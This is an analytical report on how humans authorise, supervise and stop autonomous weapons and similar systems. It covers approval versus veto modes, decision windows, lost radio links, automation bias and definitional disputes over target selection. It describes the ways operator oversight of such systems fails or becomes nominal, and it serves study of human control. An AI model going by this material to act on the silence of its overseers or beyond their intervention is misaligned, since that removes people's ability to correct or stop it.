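# Human oversight of AI systems that select and execute actions in real time

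## What it means to supervise a system that chooses and acts

Human oversight of real-time AI systems covers how people authorise, watch, correct and stop machines that choose a target or an action and then act on that choice themselves. Most of the evidence comes from weapons, such as ship guns that shoot down missiles, air-defence batteries, and drones that search an area for something to attack. Software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer network, pose the same oversight problem once they act faster than a person can read what they are about to do.

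The practice is decades older than today's AI. The US Navy first put the Phalanx, a gun that finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself, aboard a carrier in 1980, according to its *MK 15* (2021). Saxon's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), citing the analysts Horowitz and Scharre, reports that by 2015 at least thirty countries had defensive weapons that fire on their own under human supervision. Countries use these weapons because a missile attack can leave too little time for a person to respond to each missile. Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), written for the Navy, describes them as "created for automated responses that exceed human reaction times". A captain who switches one to automatic accepts that nobody will approve each shot. A sailor supervises instead, and how much control that gives the sailor depends on the gun, the console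 and the orders.

In this report, the *operator* runs or supervises the system during use. The *commander* authorises its use and may be far from the console. An *engagement* is one attack on a target or group of targets, and an *unintended engagement* is force used against people or objects that neither the operator nor the commander meant to attack.

### One engagement, step by step

Armed forces divide an engagement into a sequence of steps, though the number of steps varies. Eight are enough to show where the operator is involved: detect, track, identify, select, decide, release, guide, and assess.

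Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, can do nearly all of this alone. It fires at missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. The crew controls it from a local panel or from a remote one in the combat information centre, where the crew directs the ship's weapons. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a text for sailors who maintain such equipment, lists an automatic and a manual mode for use against air attack.

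*Detect* and *track* come first. One radar searches the sky and sea around the ship, and a second follows detected objects closely enough to aim the gun. The operator sees a track's position, course and speed on a screen, and newer mounts add an image from a thermal camera. At this stage the operator can still change a lot, most importantly the gun's mode. On some ships that choice is made elsewhere. *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a version in which the ship's central command system can control the gun's sensors, mode and engagement rules.

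The U.S. Navy credits Phalanx with search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, but not identification. The nearest function is evaluation, in which the gun's program determines whether a tracked object is a threat, a narrower question than what the object is or whose it is. The operator may know that a friendly helicopter is due back from that direction, but can use that knowledge only by intervening.

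*Select* means picking out an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. *Decide* means settling whether to attack the selected target now. In automatic mode, which is a *veto mode*, the program does both without pausing between them, and the gun fires unless the operator overrides it and makes it disengage. In manual mode, which is an *approval mode*, the program stops after evaluating the threat and displays a "recommend fire" indication, and the gun does not fire until the operator fires it. Both modes use the same radars and program.

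At *release* the gun opens fire at either 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute. FAS gives the burst settings as 60 rounds, 100 rounds or continuous. At the higher rate, a 60-round burst lasts 0.8 seconds, and the full 1,550-round magazine would last about 21 seconds. An operator who first notices a mistake when the gun starts firing will be too late to stop the first burst, but might prevent the second.

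In the *guide* step, the radar follows both the target and the stream of outgoing rounds, measures the gap between them and corrects the gun's aim, because the rounds cannot steer. Nobody can recall a round once it is in the air. On a missile or drone with a radio link, by contrast, this step may last minutes, and an operator may be able to divert the weapon or call off the attack.

In the last step, *assess*, the program determines whether it has destroyed the target, then either ceases fire or continues firing. The operator can check this assessment against the ship's other sensors and stop the gun if the assessment is wrong.

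Here, *execution* means every step after selection that carries out the attack, from release and guidance to impact. In automatic mode, Phalanx both selects the target and executes the attack, and the operator's role is to interrupt.

### Three official classes and three popular phrases

US policy classifies weapons mainly by who or what selects targets. The governing text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, but no new version has surfaced.

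Under the 2023 text, a *semi-autonomous* weapon is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a model of tank. The weapon may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target at the end.

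Once activated, an *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon can do the same, but is designed to let operators intervene and stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed.

The Department of Defense considers a weapon autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself, however simple its program, so the term does not require artificial intelligence in the current sense. Saxon instead separates *automatic* systems, which repeat a fixed program, from *autonomous* ones, which choose their own behaviour to reach a goal that people have set. Under that distinction, an engineer could reasonably call a gun from the 1970s automatic. The department's directive does not apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, a gap that matters for software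 agents.

Public debate mostly uses other terms. A system with a *human in the loop* waits for a person before it attacks, one with a *human on the loop* attacks unless a person stops it, and one with a *human out of the loop* attacks with nobody in a position to intervene. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous class and calls "on the loop" closest to the operator-supervised one. That leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

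| Phrase | Nearest class in the directive | Who selects the target | What a person can do after launch or activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | An operator | Possibly nothing, if the weapon homes by itself | Cruise missile sent to a chosen target |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The system | Stop the engagement | Phalanx in automatic mode |
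| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | The system | Nothing | Harpy, a drone that hunts radars |

The match is rough because the phrases suggest three levels, with autonomy at the top, while the directive has two main classes and puts operator-supervised weapons in the autonomous one. A sailor's ability to stop Phalanx therefore does not exclude it from the Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon. US policy also does not require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 directive by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the department's policy and that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 definitions do not use the phrase either.

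A weapon's classification can also differ from the way its crew is running it. Phalanx has a human in the loop in manual mode and on the loop in automatic, and a sailor can switch between them. For the purposes of senior approval, the Department of Defense treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous, whichever mode is in use. Just Security gives a newer example, the Altius drone made by the US company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that users are running a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. If so, the drone's semi-autonomous use depends partly on a procedure, which is easier to change than hardware.

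The phrases also blur selection and execution. A semi-autonomous "fire and forget" missile may find its target only after launch, when nobody can call it back. The directive allows this if the crew's tactics and procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Saxon argues from cases like these that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous is becoming "a distinction without a difference". That overlooks a difference in who chose the target. A person picked the cruise missile's target, but the last human decision with a Harpy is to launch it, before any particular radar has been selected. Saxon has a point about intervention, though, since a supervised autonomous gun can leave its operator more power to stop an attack than a semi-autonomous missile does.

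The Harpy also shows how loosely people use the terms for human control. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that there is "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets, but the company's publicity described a weapon that loiters for hours and detects, attacks and destroys radars autonomously.

### Oversight before, during and after use

Much of the oversight happens before a system is used, and for many weapons the person at the console supplies the smaller part. Engineers decide what the system can do and what its operator will see, testers try it under realistic conditions, and lawyers review it. The Department of Defense requires all of these steps for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary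 of Defense waives the requirement for urgent military need. A commander then decides whether to use the weapon in a given place, in which mode and under what limits.

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the senior approvals if they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attack, and select and engage only objects, not people. A ship gun that fires at missiles is a clear example. These weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. But they are exempt partly because an operator supervises them during use, so the exemption is much harder to justify if the operator can't really supervise them.

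Oversight *during use* means approving an attack, vetoing it, or aborting it once it is under way. The directive requires an interface that makes it easy for trained operators to understand which actions fall to them and which to the system, gives feedback on the system's status, and provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not require a live supervisor for every weapon. An autonomous weapon that no one can stop after launch could pass senior review if the officials were satisfied that its design and planned use allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

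Oversight *after use* means finding out what the system did and making changes in response. The department collects data from fielded systems and retests them when the software changes. Before fielding, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in operation. Such review can prevent further unintended engagements, but it comes too late for people already harmed.

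### What an operator needs in order to intervene

An operator-supervised weapon is, by definition, one whose operators can terminate an engagement before the damage is unacceptable, even when the weapon is malfunctioning. This is harder to achieve than it may seem, because operators need authority, time, information and a command that still works, all at the same moment.

*Authority* means that the operator may intervene without first asking someone else. On a ship where the central command system sets the gun's mode, the sailor at the gun's own panel may not have that authority. Formal permission may not be enough. A sailor who wrongly stops the gun may let a missile through, and the Department of Defense states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". An operator who expects to be blamed for a wrong veto, but not for a wrong engagement that the machine began, has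 a reason not to intervene.

*Time* is the length of the *decision window*, which runs from when an operator can first judge a proposed action to the last moment a decision can change the outcome. For Phalanx, the window closes in stages. The operator can prevent the whole engagement until the gun fires, and after that can only stop the remaining rounds from being fired.

The operator needs *information* good enough to tell a right action from a wrong one. A display that shows only the program's conclusion gives the operator little to check it against. If the radar has misidentified an object, a "recommend fire" indication will look the same as a correct one. The information also has to be current. *Latency* is the delay before an event appears on the operator's display, plus the delay before the operator's command takes effect, and both delays shorten the decision window.

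The *command* to stop has to reach the weapon and work when it arrives. The department lists jamming, degraded communications, software errors and enemy cyber-attack among the causes of failure, and any of these could disable the stop command along with the rest of the system. A Phalanx panel is on the same ship as the gun, but a drone operator's command may have to travel hundreds of kilometres on radio frequencies that an enemy may disrupt. After a *lost link*, the drone cannot receive commands and can only follow instructions it already carries.

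## Dividing authority between choosing a target and attacking it

A drone that has lost its radio link may be flying at a tank its operator picked a minute earlier, or it may be searching for any tank to attack. The operator can't stop the attack in either case. But a person has assessed the particular tank only in the first case, and much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about that difference.

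Either a person or a machine can select a target, and either can attack it. A soldier who picks a target and shoots it with a rifle does both, so no authority passes to a machine. There are four ways to give a machine some of the authority: it can only select the target, only attack it, do both with a supervisor, or do both without one. These differ most in how much the person knows about the particular object that the weapon hits.

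### What the person knows under each division

A crew can locate an air-defence radar and then attack it with a HARM, an American missile that homes on radar signals. The crew selects the target and the missile carries out the attack. The missile's onboard sensor refines the aim. Sari points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a study of the legal duty to check targets, that the sensor does not compare possible targets. The crew knows which radar it is attacking and where it is, and somebody may have studied the buildings around it. That knowledge can go out of date during the flight, but the flight is short.

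When a crew runs Phalanx in manual mode, the machine selects the target and a person carries out at least part of the attack. The sailor who fires knows how the object is moving and may have a thermal image of it. Operators reportedly divide the work with Anduril's Altius drone in this way too. Decision-support software, such as Israel's Habsora, leaves the whole attack to other people and other weapons. A later section discusses the targets Habsora proposed in Gaza.

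An arrangement in which a machine selects targets and a human attacks them is hard to define, because a person who is free to refuse a target is arguably the one selecting it. The Department of Defense considers a weapon that points out targets semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. A sailor who examines each track and sometimes declines to fire has kept that control, but one who fires at every recommendation has kept it only nominally. The United States made much the same point to the UN in 2024, writing that an operator who "reflexively" approves a weapon's recommendations exercises little, if any, judgment over the use of force.

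In automatic mode, Phalanx both chooses targets and attacks them while a sailor supervises. Two larger American air-defence systems, Aegis on ships and Patriot on land, also have autonomous functions for attacking incoming missiles. The supervisor may know a lot about the airspace but very little about the object being targeted until the system starts firing.

The Israeli Harpy drone chooses a target and attacks it without a supervisor. Its crew programs a search area before launch, and the drone carries a library of signals from hostile air-defence radars. It flies to the area, circles, compares each radar signal it picks up with the library and dives on the source of any match. If the radar shuts down before impact, the drone breaks off the attack. According to one account that Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours and has a range of more than 300 miles. The crew can launch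 it without any intelligence on where a target is. They know what kinds of radar it will attack and where it will look, but not which radar it will hit or what will be beside it.

### A group of tanks and a type of tank

Under US policy, an operator may select a *specific target group* instead of each individual object. The Department of Defense gives the examples of a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class or type of target does not qualify.

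A person can choose a specific group of targets, or specify a type and leave the weapon to determine which objects belong to it. "The eight tanks at the crossroads" is a group that somebody has seen before launch. "Any T-72 within five kilometres of the crossroads" is a type limited to an area, and nobody knows which tanks it includes until the weapon finds them. Both orders might end with the same eight tanks destroyed, but the second could also destroy a ninth that nobody knew about. Because Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, matching the model does not establish whose tank it is.

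It is unclear how narrowly an operator must define a target group. Just Security interprets the repeated word "particular" as probably ruling out targets as broad as "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier", but notes that the Pentagon has not specified the limit. Restricting a type of target to an area on a map does not obviously make it a group, since a Harpy with a small enough search area would then count as semi-autonomous.

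The same problem comes up with missiles that lock on after launch, which are fired before their seekers have found anything. The crew chooses a target, estimates where it will be when the missile arrives, and fires so that the seeker is pointed at that spot when it switches on. The area the seeker can then search is its *acquisition basket*. If two similar ships are in the basket, the seeker may be unable to distinguish the one the crew chose from the other.

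The directive still counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that other objects stay out of the basket, but it sets no minimum probability. The probability the crew can achieve depends on how recent the target's reported position is, how fast the target moves, how long the missile flies, how wide an area the seeker searches and what else is nearby. Keeping other objects out is easier when a target warship is alone in open ocean than when it is in a busy shipping lane.

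The same missile may or may not count as autonomous, depending on how a crew fires it. Sari observes that the weapon starts to resemble the Harpy if the crew widens the settings enough to let the seeker select any target of a given class within a search area. American documents also describe these missiles inconsistently. The United States told the UN that states have for decades used weapons that "can select and engage targets", and listed lock-on-after-launch missiles among them. Under the directive, a weapon that can do this without further intervention is autonomous. The two texts are consistent only if the UN submission describes what the seeker physically does and the directive describes what the crew intends it to do.

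### Weapons near the line

Sari argues that the Harpy, though old and simple, selects its targets in a way that a mine does not. A mine goes off when something triggers it, while the Harpy searches for radars, compares the signals it finds with a library and commits to one match. Under the directive, "any radar whose signal is in the library" is a type of target, so the weapon is autonomous even though its test for a target is narrow.

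The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, is harder to classify. It recognises targets by comparing camera images with features that its software learned beforehand. In normal use, the aircrew selects a target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. According to reports that Sari cites, Rafael said in 2019 that the customer's policy and rules of engagement would determine whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target should strike something else, and that it might later add automatic selection of a secondary target. With that feature, a bomb that a person had assigned to one target could strike another that its software had selected.

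In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could correct their flight paths after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. Most of this fits the semi-autonomous class, since the directive expressly lets a weapon rank targets that an operator has already selected. It is less clear whether identifying targets fits. A drone that recognises the parked bomber its pilot pointed at is carrying out the pilot's selection, but one that loses its signal early and picks out any bomber on the airfield is making its own, unless the pilot had selected all the bombers there as a group.

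The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, stems from a similar gap in the facts. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it against retreating fighters in March 2020, and credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator fully performs its strikes. The panel described the drone as attacking without a data connection, but this fits either account, because a drone also needs no connection to finish an attack on a vehicle that its operator has already marked. "Find" suggests that the drone can locate targets itself, but the panel's description of that capability does not establish who chose the target in a particular strike. Sari is also sceptical that the drone acted autonomously, because nothing in the panel's account shows it developing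 and validating targets on board as a headquarters would. That standard is much stricter than the American definition, and the Harpy would not meet it either.

The reported capability of the Russian V2U is clearer, but the evidence comes from Russia's enemy. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. Just Security relays reports that it can perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, using on-board sensors and software that also let it work where jamming has cut the radio link. If those reports are right, it belongs with the Harpy. The important difference is that a radar can be detected by its transmissions, while a drone that relies on cameras has to infer what an object is from its appearance.

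The Altius is undisputedly capable of operating autonomously, but a procedure reportedly keeps it under human control. The makers of such a drone can accurately call it autonomous or human-controlled, depending on whether they mean the machine or the procedure. The Department of Defense gives such procedures some force by requiring its top operational commanders to ensure that forces get approval before using or modifying a weapon in ways that would require senior review. A wartime policy change could still remove that barrier.

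### A formation that scatters

An example in Just Security tests the idea of a specific target group. Reconnaissance finds a particular formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The question is whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one at a time.

The case for allowing it is that these are still the tanks the operator selected. They are still a group after they drive apart, and the directive does not require them to stay close together. If it did, the enemy could cancel any selection of a group by scattering.

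The drones will have difficulty telling which tanks belong to the formation. If the swarm takes off 20 minutes after the sighting, a tank that left at the moment of the sighting at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres. That is a circle of about 314 square kilometres, and it grows while the drones fly. A drone searching it has only a picture of what such a tank looks like, which also fits tanks from another unit and perhaps a captured tank in friendly hands. The order still specifies a group, but the drone is searching for a type of tank. Just Security suggests that this arguably breaks the chain of human judgment, and considers it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

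The answer in this case should depend on whether anyone kept the tanks in view. Armed forces already treat tracking this way. Sari explains that in attacks on fleeting targets, continuous tracking keeps an identification valid until the attack, and Norway's military manual requires soldiers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. If a reconnaissance drone has followed each tank from the crossroads to its hiding place, the operator's selection still holds. If the drone lost them, the swarm is making a new selection. An exception is possible where commanders have good reason to think that no other tanks are in the area. The use of lock-on-after-launch missiles rests on the same reasoning, but with a much smaller search area.

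The directive does not mention this case, but it offers a practical answer. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. For a scattered formation, that would mean showing the operator the tanks the swarm has found and asking again. This requires a working radio link, but brigades short of radio links have the most reason to send a swarm that can search by itself.

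### The argument that the author of the profile has selected the target

Some people would say that all this attention to individual tanks misses the point. A weapon such as the Harpy attacks only what fits its *target profile*, the stored description of what it may hit, and people write the profile. The argument runs as follows:

1. To select is to apply criteria to a set of alternatives and take what meets them.
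2. People set the criteria. They decide which signals or shapes count, how close a match must be and where the weapon may look.
3. The weapon adds no criteria of its own. Given the profile and the objects in the area, the result follows.
4. Therefore the people who defined the profile selected whatever the weapon attacks, and the weapon only found it.

If this is right, hardly any existing weapons select their own targets, so almost none count as autonomous. The British government came close to this position in 2018. According to Sari, it held that Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning.

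The opening premise is incomplete because selection, as Sari analyses the ordinary word, requires alternatives, criteria and a decision that prefers some candidates to others. A person who has written criteria has not yet made that decision about any particular object, just as an employer who advertises for an engineer with five years' experience has not yet chosen whom to hire.

The claim that people set the criteria is mostly true, and it covers much of the targeting process, which Sari traces through NATO doctrine. The alliance's governing council approves which sets of targets its forces may consider. Analysts then find candidates and build a file on each, reviewers test the intelligence and the legality of an attack, and a commander approves a ranked list. Finally, a crew confirms that the object in front of it is the approved one. Today's autonomous weapons take over work near the end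 of this sequence. But the person who defined the target profile need not be the person using the weapon. An analyst may have put a radar signal in the Harpy's library years before the launch, whereas the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires that an operator has selected the target.

The third premise holds better for some sensors than for others. It fits the Harpy well because a hostile radar signal is what puts an object in the target category, so matching the signal requires little further judgment. Image recognition fits the premise badly. Sari imagines a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 that searches for several kinds of vehicle, ranks the ones it finds and divides its attacks among them. Such a weapon relies on learned visual features as a proxy for the legally relevant fact, and may be wrong when the features do not correspond to that fact. If the software also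 adjusts those features or its own threshold for a match, it is partly rewriting the profile.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because choosing a class is different from choosing its members. A general who orders troops to destroy any rocket launcher in a valley decides what kind of object they will attack, but the soldier who aims at a particular vehicle selects it. The difference is clearest when a weapon mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher and attacks it. The profile's author did not select the lorry, since the profile was meant to exclude lorries, yet something must have selected it. It would be odd to say that the author selects the target when the weapon is right but that nobody does when it is wrong.

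People can be held responsible whether or not one accepts the argument, although part of its appeal is that it keeps them responsible. The United States calls these weapons autonomous but maintains that the law of war binds the people who use a weapon, not the machine. A commander can be held responsible for launching a Harpy without having chosen the radar it hit.

### What the law asks about the particular target

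The distinction between a class of targets and its members has legal consequences. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. Sari argues from the treaty's wording, its drafting history, court judgments and national manuals that this duty concerns the actual object of attack. On this reading, someone who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still do everything feasible to verify that the vehicle on the screen is one.

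Sari breaks verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging whether it is reliable, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. With a Harpy drone, people decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but the other tasks fall wholly or partly to the drone. Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying the target at launch. He concludes that nobody can finish assessing proportionality then either, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. An operator who does not know which radar the drone will hit cannot fully weigh the danger to the people living next to it.

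According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggests instead that operators must complete verification before launch, and holds that they may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Read strictly, this would make it very hard to use a weapon like the Harpy lawfully unless the crew already knew a great deal about every radar in the area. Sari's reading leaves more room for such weapons, but it requires accepting that software carries out part of a legal duty. His case that the duty concerns individual objects is strong, but it does not by itself show that a machine's match is good enough to satisfy the duty. For a camera-guided weapon among civilian traffic, the second claim is harder to establish than the first.

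### Why states argue over "identify"

States have been trying to settle the meaning of selection at the UN, in a group of governmental experts that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and is meant to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Their main difficulty has been whether selecting a target includes identifying it. Sari follows the wording through successive drafts:

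| Date of text | What the weapon does without human intervention |
|---|---|
| 2019 | identification, selection *or* engagement |
| August 2024 | identify, select *and* engage |
| November 2024 | identify *and/or* select, and engage |
| May 2025 | select and engage |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | identify, select *and* engage |

Each function added to the definition of an autonomous weapon makes it easier to exclude a weapon from it. If the definition covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, a government can exclude a weapon by having a person perform one of the three functions, perhaps by quickly approving whatever the machine proposes. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, pressed states for a broad definition that September. Some governments feared that this would cover homing missiles they already use lawfully. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW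 Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* listed the choice of functions among the week's most debated issues. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) restored the word "identify", but only as a provisional consensus.

Some of the disagreement is about what "identify" means. Sari finds delegates using the word in five senses: detecting that something is there, recognising a target already chosen, matching an object to a profile, writing the profile, and judging an object to be a lawful target. Since people always do some of these things and machines can do others, he would go back to "select and engage", count identification as part of selection, and ask which tasks people have handed over. That seems better, because a list of tasks shows what somebody knew about the target before the attack, and keeping "identify" as a third verb in the definition gives governments room to argue about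 which verb a weapon fails to satisfy.

The June 2026 draft also covers the argument about profiles. Sari reports that, under the draft, a weapon remains autonomous even if a person has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It falls outside the definition when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. This distinction is close to the American one and has the same problem with tanks that scatter.

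Official statements still use "select" loosely. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised American targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the same report, a Pentagon official says that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Yet the United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it told the UN that it wrote this definition to describe Aegis and Phalanx. The official's statement can be true only if the software in those systems does not count as AI, or if "select" has a narrower meaning in the statement than in the definition.

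## Approval, veto, and what happens when the operator says nothing

If the sailor supervising Phalanx does nothing, the gun fires in automatic mode but not in manual mode. The mode therefore determines whether the gun fires at any target the sailor doesn't get to.

A system in approval mode carries out a proposed action only if a person agrees before the decision window closes. In veto mode, it carries out the action unless a person objects by then. Automation researchers call these "management by consent" and "management by exception". A timely yes or no has the same effect in both modes, so the modes differ only when no answer arrives in time.

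The system may receive no answer for many reasons. The operator may be content with the proposal, still studying it, or looking at a different track. The console may have frozen, or the radio link may have dropped. The system can't distinguish these cases, so it treats them all as permission in veto mode and as refusal in approval mode, even when the operator has noticed something odd and only wants ten more seconds.

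### Where the two modes sit on the scales of automation

In a 1978 MIT report on remotely controlled undersea machines, Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reproduce the scale for a study of people supervising drones. Approval mode is level 5 and veto mode is level 6, which is where the meaning of silence changes:

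| Level | What the computer does | If the operator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, a short list, or one suggestion | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the operator always, on request, or when the program determines | The action goes ahead |
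| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | The action goes ahead |

The numbers make the scale look more exact than it is. Level 6 covers both a half-second veto window and a half-hour one. One machine can also operate at several levels at once. A drone, for example, may fly without approval but need it to fire. Cummings and Mitchell criticise earlier drone experiments for assigning a single level to flying, navigation and the mission together.

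Sheridan later said that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", as Canellas and Haga (2020) report in a paper on automated cars. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and doubt that such scales predict human performance well enough to guide the design of highly automated systems. The scale shows what a system does by default, but not whether an operator at level 5 exercises more judgment than one at level 6.

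Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, set out a shorter scale for weapons with five levels and judged each one (*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*). At level 1, the ideal, a commander or operator knows the target area fully at the time of the attack, has time to deliberate, and can call the attack off quickly. At level 2, the program offers several possible targets and a person chooses. Sharkey would accept this if the person really weighs each one, but worries that people will take the top item on a ranked list.

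Sharkey rejects level 3 (approval mode), level 4 (veto mode) and level 5, in which humans have no part in selecting or attacking targets. He bases his case against approval on a study of an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who approved a computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

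He expects a short veto time to make the bias worse, and he also objects to veto mode on legal grounds. The law of war contains presumptions that protect civilians in cases of doubt, and a weapon that attacks unless someone intervenes works against those presumptions.

The objection to approval concerns how well people check, so a better display or more time might fix it. The legal objection to veto mode would still apply with an excellent operator, because the system also attacks targets the operator has no time to examine. That objection is much weaker when there is little doubt about what the targets are. Applied without exceptions, Sharkey's verdict on level 4 would forbid a ship to leave Phalanx in automatic mode during a missile attack, even though few objects flying at the ship at missile speed could be civilian.

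### Weapons that can switch between modes

Patriot and Aegis crews, like Phalanx crews, can choose between automatic engagement and a mode in which a person gives the order to fire. The United States has officially acknowledged Aegis's automatic capability. Sharkey attributes Patriot's shooting down of two allied aircraft during the Iraq war to the demand for a fast veto. The incidents count against veto mode only if the crews were using it, and the system's ability to run in that mode doesn't establish that they were.

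Sources disagree about whether the South Korean SGR-A1 has an automatic mode at all. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed this sentry gun for the Korean Demilitarized Zone and had prototypes by 2006. Published descriptions agree on much of how it works. It uses cameras and a laser rangefinder to find and track a person, treats that person as an enemy by default, and uses voice recognition to check for an access code. If the person doesn't give a valid code within a short time, the possible responses are an alarm, rubber bullets or lethal fire. An operator can talk to the person through a microphone and speaker and can override the gun.

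A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described two ways of firing the robot's gun, by a soldier or by the robot itself in a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman denied that the robots could fire automatically at what they detect. The company may have removed or disabled a mode that an earlier version had, or the 2008 description may have been wrong. The project is classified, and the number of guns in service is unknown.

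If the automatic mode does exist, the gun could kill someone when that person doesn't give the code and the operator doesn't intervene. The person might be injured or might not understand the demand. Because the gun targets people, it would not qualify for the exemption from senior review that American policy gives Phalanx.

A switch also makes it possible to mistake one mode for the other. An operator who believes the console is in approval mode may take extra time over a doubtful track, and the weapon will fire during that time if the console is really in veto mode. Pilots make this kind of error. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that took the same input as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. In a simulator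 experiment that Mumaw and colleagues reported in 2001, pilots noticed only one of 32 unexpected mode changes.

Drone supervisors are also prone to confusing automation settings. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises US Air Force experiments in which people did better when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. The researchers attributed this partly to participants losing track of which setting applied. A console that needs approval to attack one kind of target but attacks another kind by default could cause the same confusion.

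### A thousand proposals

Suppose that a system proposes 1,000 attacks and 20 of them are on wrong targets. The operator has time to examine half of the proposals, including half of the wrong ones. Among those examined, the operator catches 70% of the wrong proposals and mistakenly stops 5% of the right ones. These rates are invented to illustrate the effect of the default.

The half that the operator examines contains 10 wrong proposals and 490 right ones. In both modes, the operator stops 7 of the wrong ones, lets 3 through, and also stops about 25 of the right ones. The unexamined half contains the same mix, and the system attacks all 500 of those in veto mode and none in approval mode.

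| Mode | Wrong targets attacked | Right targets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, half examined | 13 | about 25 |
| Approval, half examined | 3 | about 515 |
| Either mode, all examined | 6 | 49 |

Approval mode prevents 10 wrong attacks at the price of 490 right ones. It is therefore the better default if a wrong attack is more than 49 times as bad as a missed one. More generally, if *p* is the share of unexamined proposals that are wrong, approval is better when

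cost of a wrong attack ÷ cost of a missed attack > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

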